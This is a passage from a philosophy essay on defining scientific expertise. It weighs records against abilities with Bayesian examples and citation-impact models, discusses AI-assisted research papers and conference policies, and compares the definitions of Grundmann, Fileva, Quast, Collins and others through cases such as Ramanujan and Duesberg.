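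Croce's wording makes it easier to exclude these engineers than to exclude Hardy, because the engineers did not answer any question about the universe. But it would be odd to say that someone who invents a new kind of telescope contributes nothing to astronomy. If Croce accepts that such an inventor does contribute, he again needs the requirement that experts contribute through understanding.

This requirement sensibly distinguishes between instrument makers. The programmer whose puzzle software Smith used did not need to know much about the theory of tilings to be useful to him. Kaplan and Joseph Myers wrote their programs to measure properties that mathematicians study, and they could tell from the output how remarkable the hat was. Penzias and Wilson built some of their own equipment, and to design it they had to know which errors could look like a signal from space. Making an instrument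 can be as good a sign of expertise in a science as writing a paper, if the design depends on knowledge of that science.

Funders may know even less about the research they make possible. In 1879 the chemist Constantin Fahlberg discovered saccharin when he noticed a sweet taste on his hands. According to Yaqub, a sugar-importing company had established and maintained the research programme he was working on. The company's money contributed to chemistry, and it could have paid for other useful research too. If every reliable way of bringing about progress counted as expertise, anyone rich enough to hire good scientists would be an expert in all those scientists' subjects.

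Choosing what to fund is different from paying for it. An official who can regularly tell which of fifty proposals will succeed, and why, may need to understand the field almost as well as the applicants do. If she makes those judgements herself, rather than relying on the expertise of a panel of scientists, she has a good claim to be an expert, even if she could not carry out any of the projects.

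## Is expertise an ability to contribute or a record of contributions?

A patient with hives once advanced pharmacology with a chance remark, while some doctors who could run excellent clinical trials have never had the opportunity. The patient has a better claim to expertise than these doctors if expertise is a record of contributions, but the doctors have the better claim if it is an ability to contribute.

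That comparison favours the ability reading, but the record reading has some appeal. A record is easier to check than an ability, which nobody can observe directly. Universities and academies select people largely for what they have already done. If someone asks why Marie Curie was an expert, the natural answer is a list of her discoveries. But all this might only show that a record is good evidence of expertise, not that expertise is the record itself.

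### Before the first contribution

The main argument against the record reading is short:

1. Some people need expertise to make their first contribution to a field.
2. While they are working on it, they have no record of contributing to that field.
3. Therefore someone can be an expert without having a record.

The first premise does not cover accidental discoveries, but one skilled first contribution is enough to satisfy it. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) note in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* that Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize in Physics for the first paper he published, which he wrote with his supervisor, David Gross. It showed that the force binding quarks together weakens as the quarks get closer.

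A supporter of the record reading could say that writing the paper took talent and training but not expertise, and that Wilczek became an expert by writing it, much as people become parents by having a child. But publication changed little about what he knew or could do. He was as good a person to ask about the force between quarks the week before the paper appeared as the week after.

Requiring several contributions does not help. Suppose an expert must have made three, and a researcher with two is finishing her third. If the earlier work has made her better at research, her improved ability is what makes her an expert. If it has not, the third contribution only gives other people more evidence of what she could already do.

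The second premise depends on what belongs in a record. Before anyone writes a good paper, she has solved hundreds of set problems and probably found mistakes in other people's arguments. A supporter of the record reading could count these as her record. But most of the problems had known answers, so solving them added nothing to the field. If solving them counts, the record reading no longer requires contributions, only that an expert has exercised her ability somewhere, which is almost certainly true of everyone who can do research.

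The argument therefore succeeds, and a record of contributions is not necessary for expertise. It could still be sufficient, in which case nobody who had made real contributions could stop being an expert.

### Peter Duesberg

In 1970 the molecular biologist Peter Duesberg and his colleague Peter Vogt reported that a tumour-causing bird virus has genetic material that harmless strains lack. Duesberg's work helped to identify the first known cancer-causing gene. The University of California, Berkeley gave him tenure at 36, and the National Academy of Sciences elected him at 49. In 1987 he began arguing in print that HIV is harmless. According to the Gulf Today column *Farewell to Duesberg a godfather of scientific disinformation* (2026), he called the virus "a pussycat". He blamed AIDS on recreational drugs and on the drugs used to treat it, and kept to this view after the evidence had refuted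 it. In 2000 he sat on a panel that advised South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki. Two studies later attributed more than 330,000 deaths to the Mbeki government's AIDS policies, which Duesberg's writings had helped to shape.

Grundmann uses Duesberg to show that awards and citations mainly reflect past expertise. A record of contributions can grow but not shrink. The same is true of common measures such as total citations and the h-index, the largest number *h* such that a scientist has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. In 2000, Duesberg still had his discoveries of the 1970s to his credit, but he had become a very unreliable source on HIV.

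A supporter of the record reading might reply that Duesberg's record was in cancer research, not AIDS. This is not very convincing, because HIV and the bird virus are both retroviruses, and Duesberg based his argument on what he thought he knew about retroviruses in general. The supporter could instead count only recent contributions, but the obvious reason to prefer them is that they are better evidence of what a person can do now.

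It is harder to say whether Duesberg lost his ability. Experts can be wrong about important questions, and he may have been a "rogue" expert, who was competent but ignored the evidence. In 2007 *Scientific American* published his theory that abnormal numbers of chromosomes cause cancer. The editors said he was surely wrong about HIV but might be significantly right about cancer. Croce could say that Duesberg lacked the capacity to advance AIDS research because he lacked self-scrutiny and open-mindedness, two of the research virtues Croce lists.

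Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2023), in *Psychology's Reform Movement Needs a Reconceptualization of Scientific Expertise*, object that most accounts treat expertise as something people possess and not something they do. On their view, a scientific expert is a reliable informant, which requires responsibility as well as competence, and a scientist who neglects counterevidence is not responsible. This explains why nobody should have relied on Duesberg about AIDS. But Eder and Brössel note that some experts seem to betray society's trust, which would be impossible if expertise required responsible conduct. It seems better to say that an expert can be untrustworthy, though on either view Duesberg's record did not make him reliable.

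### Untrained talent and unused ability

The ability reading has problems too. A ten-year-old with an extraordinary gift for mathematics may be able to advance the subject one day, but she is not yet an expert in it.

This objection relies on an ambiguity in "able" that Aristotle pointed out in *De Anima*. Every human being is able to know grammar in the sense that they can learn it, but only people who have already learned it can use it whenever they like. The child has only the first kind of ability. Expertise requires the second, which Ptolemy would also lack if he arrived in the present. So the ability reading does not imply that talented children are experts, as long as its supporters specify that they mean an ability a person has now.

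Another objection is that an unused ability is hard to verify. If a family doctor has never run a clinical trial, her patients cannot tell whether she could run a good one, and she may not know either.

Someone can have the ability to advance a field even if it is hard for others to tell, and a list of discoveries is not the only evidence of that ability. Eder and Brössel count skill in criticising and improving arguments among the strongest signs by which experts recognise one another. An examiner can test for this skill in an afternoon, even in someone who has published nothing. Laypeople usually cannot test for it, so they have more reason to look at records.

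A deeper difficulty is to say what an unused research ability is. It is better understood as a probability than as a guarantee of success, because excellent researchers sometimes work on a problem for ten years and fail. Given a fair opportunity, an able researcher's knowledge and skills give her a much better chance than most people of advancing her field. This leaves Croce's definition as vague as before, but it explains why one success or failure cannot settle whether someone has the ability.

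### Goldman's mixed view

Goldman's 2001 account combines the truths an expert has already acquired ("actual attainment") with the ability to use them to answer new questions ("propensity"). Eder and Brössel describe the first as backward-looking and the second as forward-looking. The gifted child lacks the attainment, while someone who has only memorised a textbook lacks the propensity.

Attainment in this sense is what a person has come to know. She may have learned all of it from other people, so it differs from a record of contributions. Wilczek had attained a great deal before he published anything. Eder and Brössel remark that nobody can inherit Einstein's track record by adopting his beliefs. But a person who adopted them would share much of his attainment. A different mixed view could require both past contributions and present ability, but like the record reading, it would wrongly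 exclude people about to make their first contribution.

For most researchers, attainment is part of what gives them their ability, so it makes no difference whether a definition mentions it separately. It does make a difference for Hardy, who solved a problem in genetics while knowing hardly any genetics. If attainment is a separate requirement, Hardy was not an expert in biology, and he said himself that he was not. This is an advantage of the mixed view over a pure ability reading.

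The mixed view leaves open how demanding the ability should be. Goldman's wording counts the pathologist who diagnoses difficult samples as an expert, while Croce's does not. Adding a requirement about the past cannot resolve this disagreement, because the pathologist already meets that requirement.

### How much a record proves

If expertise is at least partly an ability, a record is evidence of it. Eder and Brössel call a track record a significant indicator, provided that it lists only what people achieved independently of others. But Grundmann thinks laypeople can check a record mainly where experts make predictions that anyone can later verify, as weather forecasters do. He points out that historians and mathematicians rarely make such predictions. Eder and Brössel reply that a record can also include proofs, new data, crucial experiments and new methods, though they agree that laypeople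 often cannot judge these. Grundmann adds that citations are a poor guide even to past ability, since controversial papers and surveys attract so many.

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, shows how much a result should count. Consider an invented example. Of 1,000 candidates for research posts, 10 per cent have the ability to advance their field. Over a few years, an able candidate has a probability of 0.3 of producing a notable result, and each of the others has a probability of 0.03. About 30 of the 100 able candidates will produce a result, and so will about 27 of the other 900. If an employer knows only that a candidate has produced one notable result, the probability that the candidate is able is

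(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.03) = 0.03 / 0.057 ≈ 53%.

One success raises the probability from 10 per cent to just over half. It is strong evidence, since able candidates are ten times as likely to succeed, but able candidates are also rare. With two independent results, the probability becomes

(0.1 × 0.3²) / (0.1 × 0.3² + 0.9 × 0.03²) = 0.009 / 0.00981 ≈ 92%.

A second result is much weaker evidence of ability if it is not independent of the first. Suppose that the second result is an easy extension of the first, so that among candidates who have the first, an able one will get the second with probability 0.6 and any other with probability 0.5. With both results, the probability that a candidate is able rises only to about 57 per cent. A long list of publications from one lucky discovery may therefore be little better evidence than the discovery alone.

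Outside help can weaken the evidence further. If a generous supervisor or a powerful tool raises the other candidates' probability of a result from 0.03 to 0.15, about 135 of them will have one, along with the same 30 able candidates. The probability that a candidate with one result is able then falls to 0.03 / 0.165, or about 18 per cent, and raising it above 90 per cent would take seven independent results instead of two. Help may also make able people more productive. If it doubles their probability of a result to 0.6, a candidate with one result has about a 31 per cent probability of being able, still far below 53 per cent.

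The number of able candidates is the same in every version of these calculations, but their results have become harder to distinguish from everyone else's. The calculations therefore do not show that people with help are less able than people without it.

### People with no record

The lack of a record is weak evidence of inability when someone has had only one opportunity to contribute. In the original example, an able candidate has a 70 per cent chance of producing nothing, and any other candidate has a 97 per cent chance. Learning that someone has produced nothing therefore lowers the probability that she is able only from 10 per cent to about 7 per cent. If she has had ten such independent opportunities and produced nothing each time, the probability falls below half of 1 per cent.

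This assumes that she had the opportunities. Someone who never had the time, money or equipment for research would have no results whether or not she was able, so having no results leaves the probability that she is able at exactly 10 per cent. If an employer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that she had an opportunity, the probability falls only to about 9.5 per cent. For the same reason, a masked ability, such as that of a chemist without a laboratory, doesn't show up in a record.

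Two people who have contributed nothing to a field are equally inexpert if expertise is a record of contributions, even if one had ten opportunities to contribute and the other had none. Defining expertise as an ability to contribute lets an employer treat them differently. On that definition, employers looking for able people should ask what opportunities a candidate had before counting her contributions.

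### Separating a stable factor from luck

The numbers in that example are invented, but researchers have tried to estimate how much luck there is in real careers. Sinatra and colleagues started with 236,884 physicists who published in the *Physical Review* journals between 1893 and 2010. They focused on 2,887 who had published over a span of at least 20 years, written at least ten papers, and published at least once every five years. They measured a paper's impact by counting the citations it received in the ten years after publication.

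Most of these physicists published their most-cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers because of how many papers they published at each stage. Sinatra and colleagues found the same pattern when they randomly shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's papers. The most-cited paper was equally likely to be anywhere in a physicist's sequence of papers, so the pattern doesn't show that ability declines. Wilczek's great paper was his first, and Kenneth Wilson's most-cited paper was the 17th of 48. The chemist John Fenn did his Nobel-winning work after Yale had forced him to retire.

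If luck explained everything, physicists would differ only in how many papers they wrote, and each paper's impact would be a random draw from the same distribution. This did not fit the data, because some physicists had highly cited papers far more consistently than others. Sinatra and colleagues therefore proposed that

*c* = *Q* × *p*,

where *c* is the paper's impact, *p* is the potential of the project, and *Q* measures how much the scientist makes of her projects. Luck determines *p*, which comes from the same distribution for everyone. *Q* differs between scientists but stays the same throughout a career. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

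log *c* = log *Q* + log *p*.

If a scientist has written many papers, the good and bad luck in *p* roughly cancel out, so we can estimate her log *Q* by taking the average of log *c* across her papers and subtracting the average of log *p* across all scientists.

Three physicists who had each written about 100 papers had *Q* values of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49. A physicist with a *Q* of 1.2 would need to write at least 100 papers to expect one to reach 30 citations. With a *Q* of 10 and the same number of papers, she could expect her best paper to reach about 250.

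Luck still mattered more than *Q* to the impact of any single paper. Sinatra and colleagues estimated the variance of log *p* at 0.93 and that of log *Q* at 0.21. Since the two are uncorrelated in the model, *Q* accounts for 0.21 / 1.14, or about 18 per cent, of the variation in log impact. One famous paper is therefore fairly weak evidence of its author's *Q*. A long series is much better evidence, and the error in estimating *Q* fell below 10 per cent after about 20 papers.

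*Q* also seemed to be stable. Sinatra and colleagues took 823 physicists with at least 50 papers and estimated *Q* separately from the first and second halves of each physicist's work. In 95 per cent of cases, the two estimates differed by no more than chance would produce. *Q* also distinguished Nobel laureates from other physicists better than total citations, the h-index or the number of papers did.

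The ability reading fits these findings well, because they suggest that a record reflects something lasting about its author as well as luck. *Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) applied the model to other creative work, including films, music and books. But the main study followed only people who kept publishing, so it cannot show that scholars who stop keep their ability, and it provides no evidence about people who never had an opportunity. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that their data leave out young scientists who quit early.

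A stable *Q* also doesn't mean that people work equally well all the time. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) examines changes within careers, including periods when a person's most successful works cluster together, and presents its model as consistent with the *Q*-model. A supporter of the ability reading can accept such streaks, since people may be able to do more at some times than at others.

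### Is the stable factor ability?

The researchers describe *Q* in different ways. In *New study*, Northeastern University's announcement of the research, Albert-László Barabási calls it "a combination of ability, education, and knowledge". Roberta Sinatra says there that it is "not a measure of the quality of a scientist" but of how the scientific community perceives the scientist's output. *Q* may also reflect the scientist's institution, location or gender. The paper concedes that the mathematics would be the same if *Q* represented something other than ability.

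The physicist M. V. Simkin criticises the interpretation of *Q* as talent in *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (2020). *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (Simkin, 2021) offers a rival explanation, using a model in which no scientist has any talent. In the model, scientists copy many of their citations from other papers' reference lists. They are more likely to copy a citation if its author is already well cited, with a probability proportional to the logarithm of the author's total citations.

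Simkin simulated 1,000 scientists with 25 papers each. In more than half the simulations, at least one scientist had written three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. The probability would be about 0.2 per cent if every paper's success were independent of its author. So a few scientists can have far more than their share of successful papers even if they are no better than anyone else. Simkin also argues that Sinatra and colleagues calculated one of the curves for their luck-only model incorrectly. When he corrected this and repeated the comparison on his simulated data, the luck-only model fitted much less badly, though the *Q*-model still fitted better.

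There is independent evidence that scientists copy citations. Simkin and a colleague had traced identical misprints through reference lists and estimated that scientists copy about 80 per cent of their citations from other papers. A made-up reference in a publisher's template collected 400 citations. Simkin's simulation shows that copying could produce such patterns, but not that it explains all of them. The simulated scientists publish all their papers at the start, so the model does not test whether *Q* is stable over a career. Simkin also finds that 27 per cent of the winners of the Abel Prize, a leading award in mathematics, are among the most-cited 0.93 per cent of mathematicians, and concludes that citation cannot be completely random.

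Success may also improve later work. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) cites research showing that people who narrowly won a grant later received more than twice as much further funding as those who narrowly missed one. The winners were probably no more able at the start, but the funding gave them more opportunities and may have made some of them better researchers. In that case, early luck would have produced real ability, and a high *Q* could reflect both the luck and the ability.

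Ibrahim and Zaki tried to separate lasting differences from this kind of momentum among programmers who publish open-source software packages. They measured a work's impact by how many other packages came to depend on it, then calculated how strongly the impacts of a programmer's works were correlated depending on how far apart they were in the sequence. Lasting differences between programmers should keep even distant works correlated, while the effect of momentum should fade with distance. In their main analysis, lasting differences explained about a fifth of the persistence of impact, and momentum explained the rest. They regard this division as unsettled because other ways of handling gaps in the data raised the share explained by lasting differences to about a third, or to all of it.

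Their stable factor also combines skill with visibility and position on the platform, so they do not call it ability. They advise employers to look for consistency across many works rather than one big hit. When they randomly split the works in each career of at least three works into halves, the average impacts of the halves had a correlation of 0.29. For careers of at least ten works, the correlation was 0.53. A longer record is more informative, but it may partly reflect that the programmer was already well known.

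### Papers whose main ideas come from AI

AI has become another kind of outside help. In September 2025 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described how GPT-5 had helped him with a proof in quantum complexity theory. He wrote that AI almost certainly could not yet write a good research paper by itself, but could help people get unstuck if they otherwise knew what they were doing (quoted in Willison, 2025). Such help does not greatly weaken a result as evidence of expertise, because people who do not know what they are doing cannot make much use of it.

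By November 2026 this had changed. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper on minimum spanning trees, which connect every point in a network using links with the lowest total weight. They gave an algorithm that makes no random choices and runs in time proportional to the size of the network. Computer scientists had wanted such an algorithm for decades. Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own work was to verify, simplify and clarify the result.

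On the record reading, this paper gives its authors the same claim to expertise as if they had found the algorithm themselves, unless supporters of that reading count only the authors' own share of the work. On the ability reading, it is evidence that they can check and improve a difficult argument, which takes considerable knowledge of algorithms, but not that they could have had the main ideas. They may well be capable of equally good ideas, but the evidence for that has to come from elsewhere, such as their work before such models existed. Because they said plainly what the AI had done, readers can tell which ability the paper shows. Otherwise, readers would have to guess how likely a less able author was to produce it with the same model.

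AI also makes an old problem for Croce's definition more pressing. If someone can reliably settle open questions by giving them to a model, she seems to have the capacity to advance the field. But she may be no more of an expert than Max, who gets his mathematics from a famous friend. Uygun Tunç and Tunç allow an expert to be a team or a system of people and instruments, so they could credit the expertise to the person and the model together. An employer still needs to know what the person adds. One test is whether other people do equally well with the same model. If they do, her success isn't evidence of any special ability. If she regularly gets results that they cannot, she probably contributes something, perhaps by choosing better questions or noticing when an answer is wrong.

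Ibrahim and Zaki looked for signs that AI had changed whose software succeeds. They compared the same programmers before 2020 and after the start of 2023, and used an earlier group to allow for ageing. The weight of the stable factor did not detectably change, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out moderate shifts. Their data end in September 2025 and do not show who used AI. The comparison also covers only people who had a record before these tools arrived. AI makes newcomers' records much harder to interpret, because there is no earlier work to compare them with.

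Conferences have begun to ask for other evidence. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, requires authors to state how they used generative AI and to take full responsibility for their papers. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. STOC's experimental rules go further than those of AISTATS. They allow authors to use AI, but limit each author to five papers, make the list of submissions public with authors' names, and require a video for every paper in which an author explains the work. The list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, while the two previous editions had drawn about 800. This suggests that a submission is now weaker evidence about its author than it used to be, although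 some of the increase may come from able researchers becoming more productive.

The video provides a second piece of evidence. In the earlier example, outside help left a candidate with one result only an 18 per cent probability of being able. Suppose that 90 per cent of able candidates can explain their result well, but only 30 per cent of the others can. A good explanation then raises the probability from 18 to 40 per cent, which is still lower than the 53 per cent that the result alone would have given without the help.

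A video is a limited test because only one author has to appear, which shows little about the others, and the speaker can rehearse a script written by someone else or an AI. Even a speaker who fully understands the proof may not be able to find new ones, just as someone can master the solution to Connect Four but be unable to have discovered it. A live discussion would be harder to fake, because other researchers could change an assumption and ask which step of the proof would fail. They could also ask someone who has never published the same kind of question.

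## Rival and repaired definitions tested on the same cases

When researchers question someone about a proof, they test how well she reasons about the subject, whether or not she has ever advanced it. Grundmann thinks superior reasoning and superior evidence together make someone an expert. Other definitions appeal to independent judgement, the services experts provide or the communities they belong to. Under nearly all of these definitions, the pathologist who could never improve the criteria she applies is an expert. Philosophers therefore need other kinds of cases to choose between the definitions, and Grundmann supplies two.

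### The free rider

Grundmann starts from eight claims about experts that he regards as platitudes, and rejects any definition that conflicts with one of them. Two of these claims are that experts are more competent than laypeople and that nobody becomes an expert just by hearing or reading a lot of truths. He then constructs the best definition he can for philosophers who explain expertise by true belief. On this definition, someone is an expert in a domain at a time if and only if she is more competent in it than most people at that time, and is also sufficiently competent. "Competent" means able to reliably form many beliefs about the domain. The word "many" excludes sceptics, who avoid mistakes by believing almost nothing, and "sufficiently" excludes phrenologists.

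Grundmann thinks the definition still fails. His counterexample is Max, who gets all his mathematics from a famous friend, Andrew. Max can form a vast number of mathematical beliefs this way, nearly all of them true. He therefore meets the definition, yet he is clearly not an expert. Requiring knowledge instead of true belief makes no difference, since people can gain knowledge from a trustworthy friend.

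Max is a harder case than Denny, the ski instructor who memorised the answers to a physiology examination, because Max, unlike Denny, can answer questions nobody foresaw. If Andrew can solve open problems, Max can even give true answers to disputed questions in mathematics, which is how Croce says experts contribute. Croce would reply that Max lacks the capacity to contribute because he lacks understanding, but it may be simpler to say that the capacity is Andrew's.

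A defender of the definition based on true belief could say the same about Max's competence. Grundmann stipulates that competence need not involve any virtue for which the person deserves credit, so Max qualifies as an expert. But a defender who drops this stipulation has to explain what makes a competence someone's own, and cannot do so by appealing to the truth of the person's beliefs.

### Ramanujan

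A definition that requires understanding easily excludes Max, because nobody comes to understand mathematics just by hearing which theorems are true. Grundmann thinks such a definition is too strict, because it would also exclude Ramanujan. He assumes that understanding mathematics requires the ability to give proofs, and Ramanujan had no proofs of many of his solutions. Yet Ramanujan was intuitively an expert, and laypeople should have deferred to him because he was extremely reliable.

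The point about deference adds little to Grundmann's argument, because Max is also extremely reliable. A layperson who cannot reach Andrew should defer to Max, but this does not make Max an expert. The argument therefore depends on the intuition that Ramanujan was an expert, which hardly anyone would dispute, and on the disputed claim that he lacked understanding.

Eder and Brössel doubt that Ramanujan lacked understanding. They point out that he could not provide proof in the standard form of his time. Fileva even mentions him as a likely example of someone who taught himself to understand a field as well as trained researchers do.

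Eder and Brössel's doubt seems justified. A student can check every line of a proof without understanding why the theorem holds, and understanding may not require proof. Ramanujan produced thousands of formulas, most of them correct and many of them closely related. It is hard to see how he could have done this without grasping how they were connected. His understanding had gaps, and Hardy traced some of his mistakes about prime numbers to his ignorance of functions of complex numbers. But Croce requires only that an expert understand the domain better than most people do, and Ramanujan surely did.

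A cleaner counterexample would be someone to whom true theorems simply occurred, but who had no idea how they were related. Mathematicians would be wise to consult her, but they might see her as a reliable instrument rather than a fellow expert.

### Evidence and independent judgement

Grundmann's own definition is meant to exclude Max and include Ramanujan. Someone is an expert in a domain at a given time if and only if:

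1. she has more evidence about the domain than the majority of people at that time;
2. she has better skills than the majority for reasoning from this evidence; and
3. she is sufficiently competent in the domain on the basis of her evidence and skills.

Skills are better in this sense if they lead more reliably from accurate evidence to true conclusions. Max fails the second condition because his evidence is Andrew's word, and anyone else could reason from it equally well.

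Ramanujan fits Grundmann's definition only if he reasoned from evidence. Perhaps he did, by calculating many examples and noticing patterns in them, but then he seems to have grasped some of the connections that make up understanding. If the results merely came to him, he was reliable without reasoning, and Grundmann's definition excludes him too. His case therefore gives Grundmann little reason to prefer a definition based on evidence to one based on understanding.

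Grundmann's comparison with the majority raises another difficulty. Eder and Brössel report Watson's objection that if all the laypeople in a domain died, most of the surviving experts would not intuitively lose their expertise. On Grundmann's definition many of them would, because they would no longer have more evidence than most people. He could drop the comparison and require only sufficient competence, but he does not say how much competence is sufficient, so the definition would then decide few cases. For example, a final-year medical student has far more evidence about disease than most people and reasons from it better, but whether she is an expert depends entirely on where Grundmann sets the minimum.

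Fileva doubts that comparison with other people is enough to define expertise. Democritus may have had more true beliefs about matter than anyone else in ancient Greece, she notes, but that would not by itself make him an expert on what matter is made of. Her account requires true beliefs, deep understanding, and the ability to form justified beliefs about the subject without relying entirely on another expert's testimony. A coffee connoisseur, for instance, must be able to judge a batch by tasting it herself. Max lacks both this ability and the required understanding.

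Fileva deliberately leaves open what it means to rely "entirely" on someone else. If Max learned to check Andrew's answers to a few simple equations, he would no longer rely entirely on Andrew, but he would still not be an expert. Demanding complete independence would be much worse. Uygun Tunç (2022), in *We should redefine scientific expertise*, points out that an astronomer often could not calibrate the space telescope that supplies her data and must trust the specialists who can. A reasonable compromise is to require independence on the kind of question people consult the expert about. The astronomer should be able to say for herself what the data imply about a galaxy, even if she has to trust an engineer about the telescope's mirror.

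### Expertise as a service

Quast (2016), in *Expertise*, asks why people need the concept of an expert, a method he takes from the philosopher Edward Craig. He answers that people have limited time and skill, so they need to pick out others who can do difficult things for them. He defines an expert for a range of tasks as someone who is more competent at them than some relevant group, and competent enough to perform difficult services accurately and reliably. The expert must also deserve credit for her success and have a particular responsibility for the tasks. Reading out a recipe for Bolognese sauce, however well, does not make anyone an expert, because it is not difficult.

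The condition about credit excludes people like Max. Quast (2018), in *Towards a Balanced Account of Expertise*, describes another free rider, Kobe, who has a reputation as an expert translator from Swahili into English. Kobe always delivers brilliant translations, but he secretly pays freelancers to write them because he cannot do it himself. Although Kobe is good at managing a network of translators, Quast denies that he is an expert in translating Swahili. Quast uses the case against the view that expertise is merely a role other people assign, since that view would have to count Kobe as an expert even if everyone knew about the arrangement.

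Quast's approach helps with the question of how competent an expert must be, because the answer can depend on what people want from her. He makes a similar point about competence in general. His seven-year-old son may count as competent at free throws in the schoolyard if he makes 35 per cent of them, but no professional basketball team would accept that rate.

The drawback is that people can lose their expertise without losing any skill. Quast says that Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, is probably not an expert in anything, because he has nobody to serve. He says that chess grandmasters are highly competent but are not experts unless they teach, and he accuses psychologists who call them experts of confusing expertise with competence. In the 2018 paper he adds that experts can forfeit their status by refusing to serve. In his example, a wine expert correctly values an inherited cellar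 but will not explain his disappointing offer to the heir. Quast thinks this refusal may defeat the claim that the man is an expert, although his ability to judge wine has not changed.

These verdicts are hard to accept. The heir has good reason to look for someone else, but would naturally complain that an expert had refused to explain himself. Quast's main linguistic evidence is that people speak of someone who "functions as an expert" but not of someone who "functions as a competent agent". This shows that "expert" sometimes names a role, but not that it always does. A person who calls a grandmaster an expert on endgames is probably describing what the grandmaster knows. In a reply to Quast, Fuller (2020) objects that his definition fails to distinguish expertise from other kinds of situated knowledge, but grants that his article contains most of what a proper account needs.

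### Reliable informants

Uygun Tunç agrees with Quast that experts have a social function, but thinks his account of that function brings in considerations from outside epistemology. In her view, a scientific expert is a reliable informant, someone who asserts competently, honestly and completely when consulted about their domain.

Uygun Tunç's main example is the social psychologist Diederik Stapel, who chose good questions and designed careful experiments, but made up the data instead of running them. Journals retracted 59 of his papers after his fraud came to light in 2011. She argues that Goldman's 2001 definition counts Stapel as an outstanding expert, because he had extensive knowledge and great skill in applying it to new questions. Yet he was a worse source of information than an ignorant person who invents numbers at random, because he knew which results his colleagues would believe.

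The same facts suggest instead that Stapel was a dishonest expert whose expertise allowed him to deceive other psychologists for years. Requiring honesty and completeness also causes problems in less scandalous cases. The GCHQ cryptographers who discovered public-key methods could not tell the public what they knew. Uygun Tunç might say that they were reliable informants for their own agency, but it would be odd if their expertise depended on who was asking. Grundmann's stroke patient cannot assert anything to anyone, so on a strict reading he has lost his expertise, although he thinks as clearly as before.

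A more attractive feature of Uygun Tunç's account is that the informant can be a group. Two schools of psychologists disagreed about how people spontaneously judge social groups. One held that people use warmth and competence, while the other proposed socioeconomic success and how progressive or conservative a group's beliefs are, and denied that warmth was fundamental. Members of both schools agreed on a joint study, which found that people use warmth, beliefs and a dimension similar to competence, and that earlier studies had underrated warmth because of how they averaged their data. Uygun Tunç argues that a group with opposing views can be more reliable than any of its members, since each side corrects the other's bias.

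Uygun Tunç holds that an expert cannot use another individual's competence as her main source, which rules out Max by himself. Max and Andrew would be reliable as a pair, but only because Andrew is, so there is no reason to credit the group with expertise. Hardy and Punnett are a better example of an expert group. Hardy lacked the biology and Punnett the algebra, but together they were a reliable source on whether dominant traits spread.

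### Membership and symptoms

Collins defines an expert as someone whom an expert community has socialised, whether or not the community's beliefs are true. This definition avoids Watson's objection because it does not compare experts with laypeople. Collins accepts that some expertise is "ubiquitous", such as speaking one's native language. Quast considers the phrase "ubiquitous expertise" self-contradictory. He thinks a fluent German speaker is an expert in German while on holiday in France, but that calling her one becomes pointless when she gets home. Collins's description of such cases seems better. On his account, the skill is the same in both countries but is rarer, and so more valuable, in France.

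Ramanujan is a difficult case for Collins's definition because he learned most of his early mathematics from books and was 26 when he joined Hardy in Cambridge. Unless his limited contact with mathematicians in India was enough to socialise him, the definition implies that he did much of his best-known early work before he was an expert. Quast argues more generally that Collins confuses how people usually acquire expertise with what expertise is, and suggests that prodigies are counterexamples.

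In *Symptoms of Expertise*, Scholz (2018) recommends looking for symptoms of expertise instead of a definition, an idea he adapts from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. No symptom is necessary or sufficient for expertise, but several together make it more likely that someone is an expert. Scholz regards understanding as an important symptom. He could therefore accept Grundmann's description of Ramanujan and still call Ramanujan an expert, because a person can lack one symptom and have enough of the others.

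Croce is unsure how symptoms relate to necessary conditions. Fever is a symptom of malaria because malaria is something distinct from its symptoms, an infection with a parasite. Likewise, if understanding makes expertise more likely, one can still ask what expertise is, and a list of symptoms does not explain that. Scholz could reply that he is clarifying the content of a concept, not diagnosing a hidden condition. Even so, his approach does little to settle the cases philosophers disagree about, which involve people who have some symptoms and not others. Quast adds that giving up on a definition can be the result of a thorough inquiry but is a poor way to start one.

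### Two ways to repair the research-based definition

Fileva suggests the simplest repair, which is to treat the ability to contribute to a field as sufficient but not necessary for expertise. The pathologist, the injured scholar and the Connect Four player are then no longer counterexamples, but Hardy still is, because he could help advance biology without being an expert in it.

This repair also leaves something much weaker than a definition. If the ability to advance a field is only sufficient for expertise, we cannot tell whether someone is an expert from the fact that she lacks it. The repaired view does not explain why the pathologist is an expert, or even rule out the patient who discovered a use for Dramamine. It needs a second condition, such as Fileva's independent judgement, to cover experts who cannot do research. But most researchers meet that condition too, and if all of them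 do, there is no need to mention research. The ability to contribute would matter separately only for someone who can advance a field and is clearly an expert in it, yet fails the second condition. Ramanujan would be an example if he had lacked understanding, but he probably did not.

The other repair is to limit Croce's definition to research experts, one kind of expert among several. This is close to his later division between innovators and practitioners. The definition then correctly excludes the pathologist, who is not a research expert.

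This repair makes it easier to deal with Hardy. Croce could exclude him by requiring research experts to advance a field through their understanding of it. If that requirement applied to all experts, it would be hard to explain why a teacher who understands the field is not an expert. A defender of the narrower definition can answer that the teacher is an expert, though not a research expert.

The repaired definition no longer defines expertise itself, so someone still has to explain what research experts have in common with pathologists and wine tasters. "Research expert" may also come to mean simply a person who is good at research. Because research is an activity, such an expert would resemble a performative expert, whereas Croce set out to define cognitive experts. Even so, this seems the better of the two repairs because it preserves the difference between mastering a subject and being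 able to extend it. That difference matters a great deal to a university filling a research post but very little to a patient who needs a diagnosis.

### The verdicts compared

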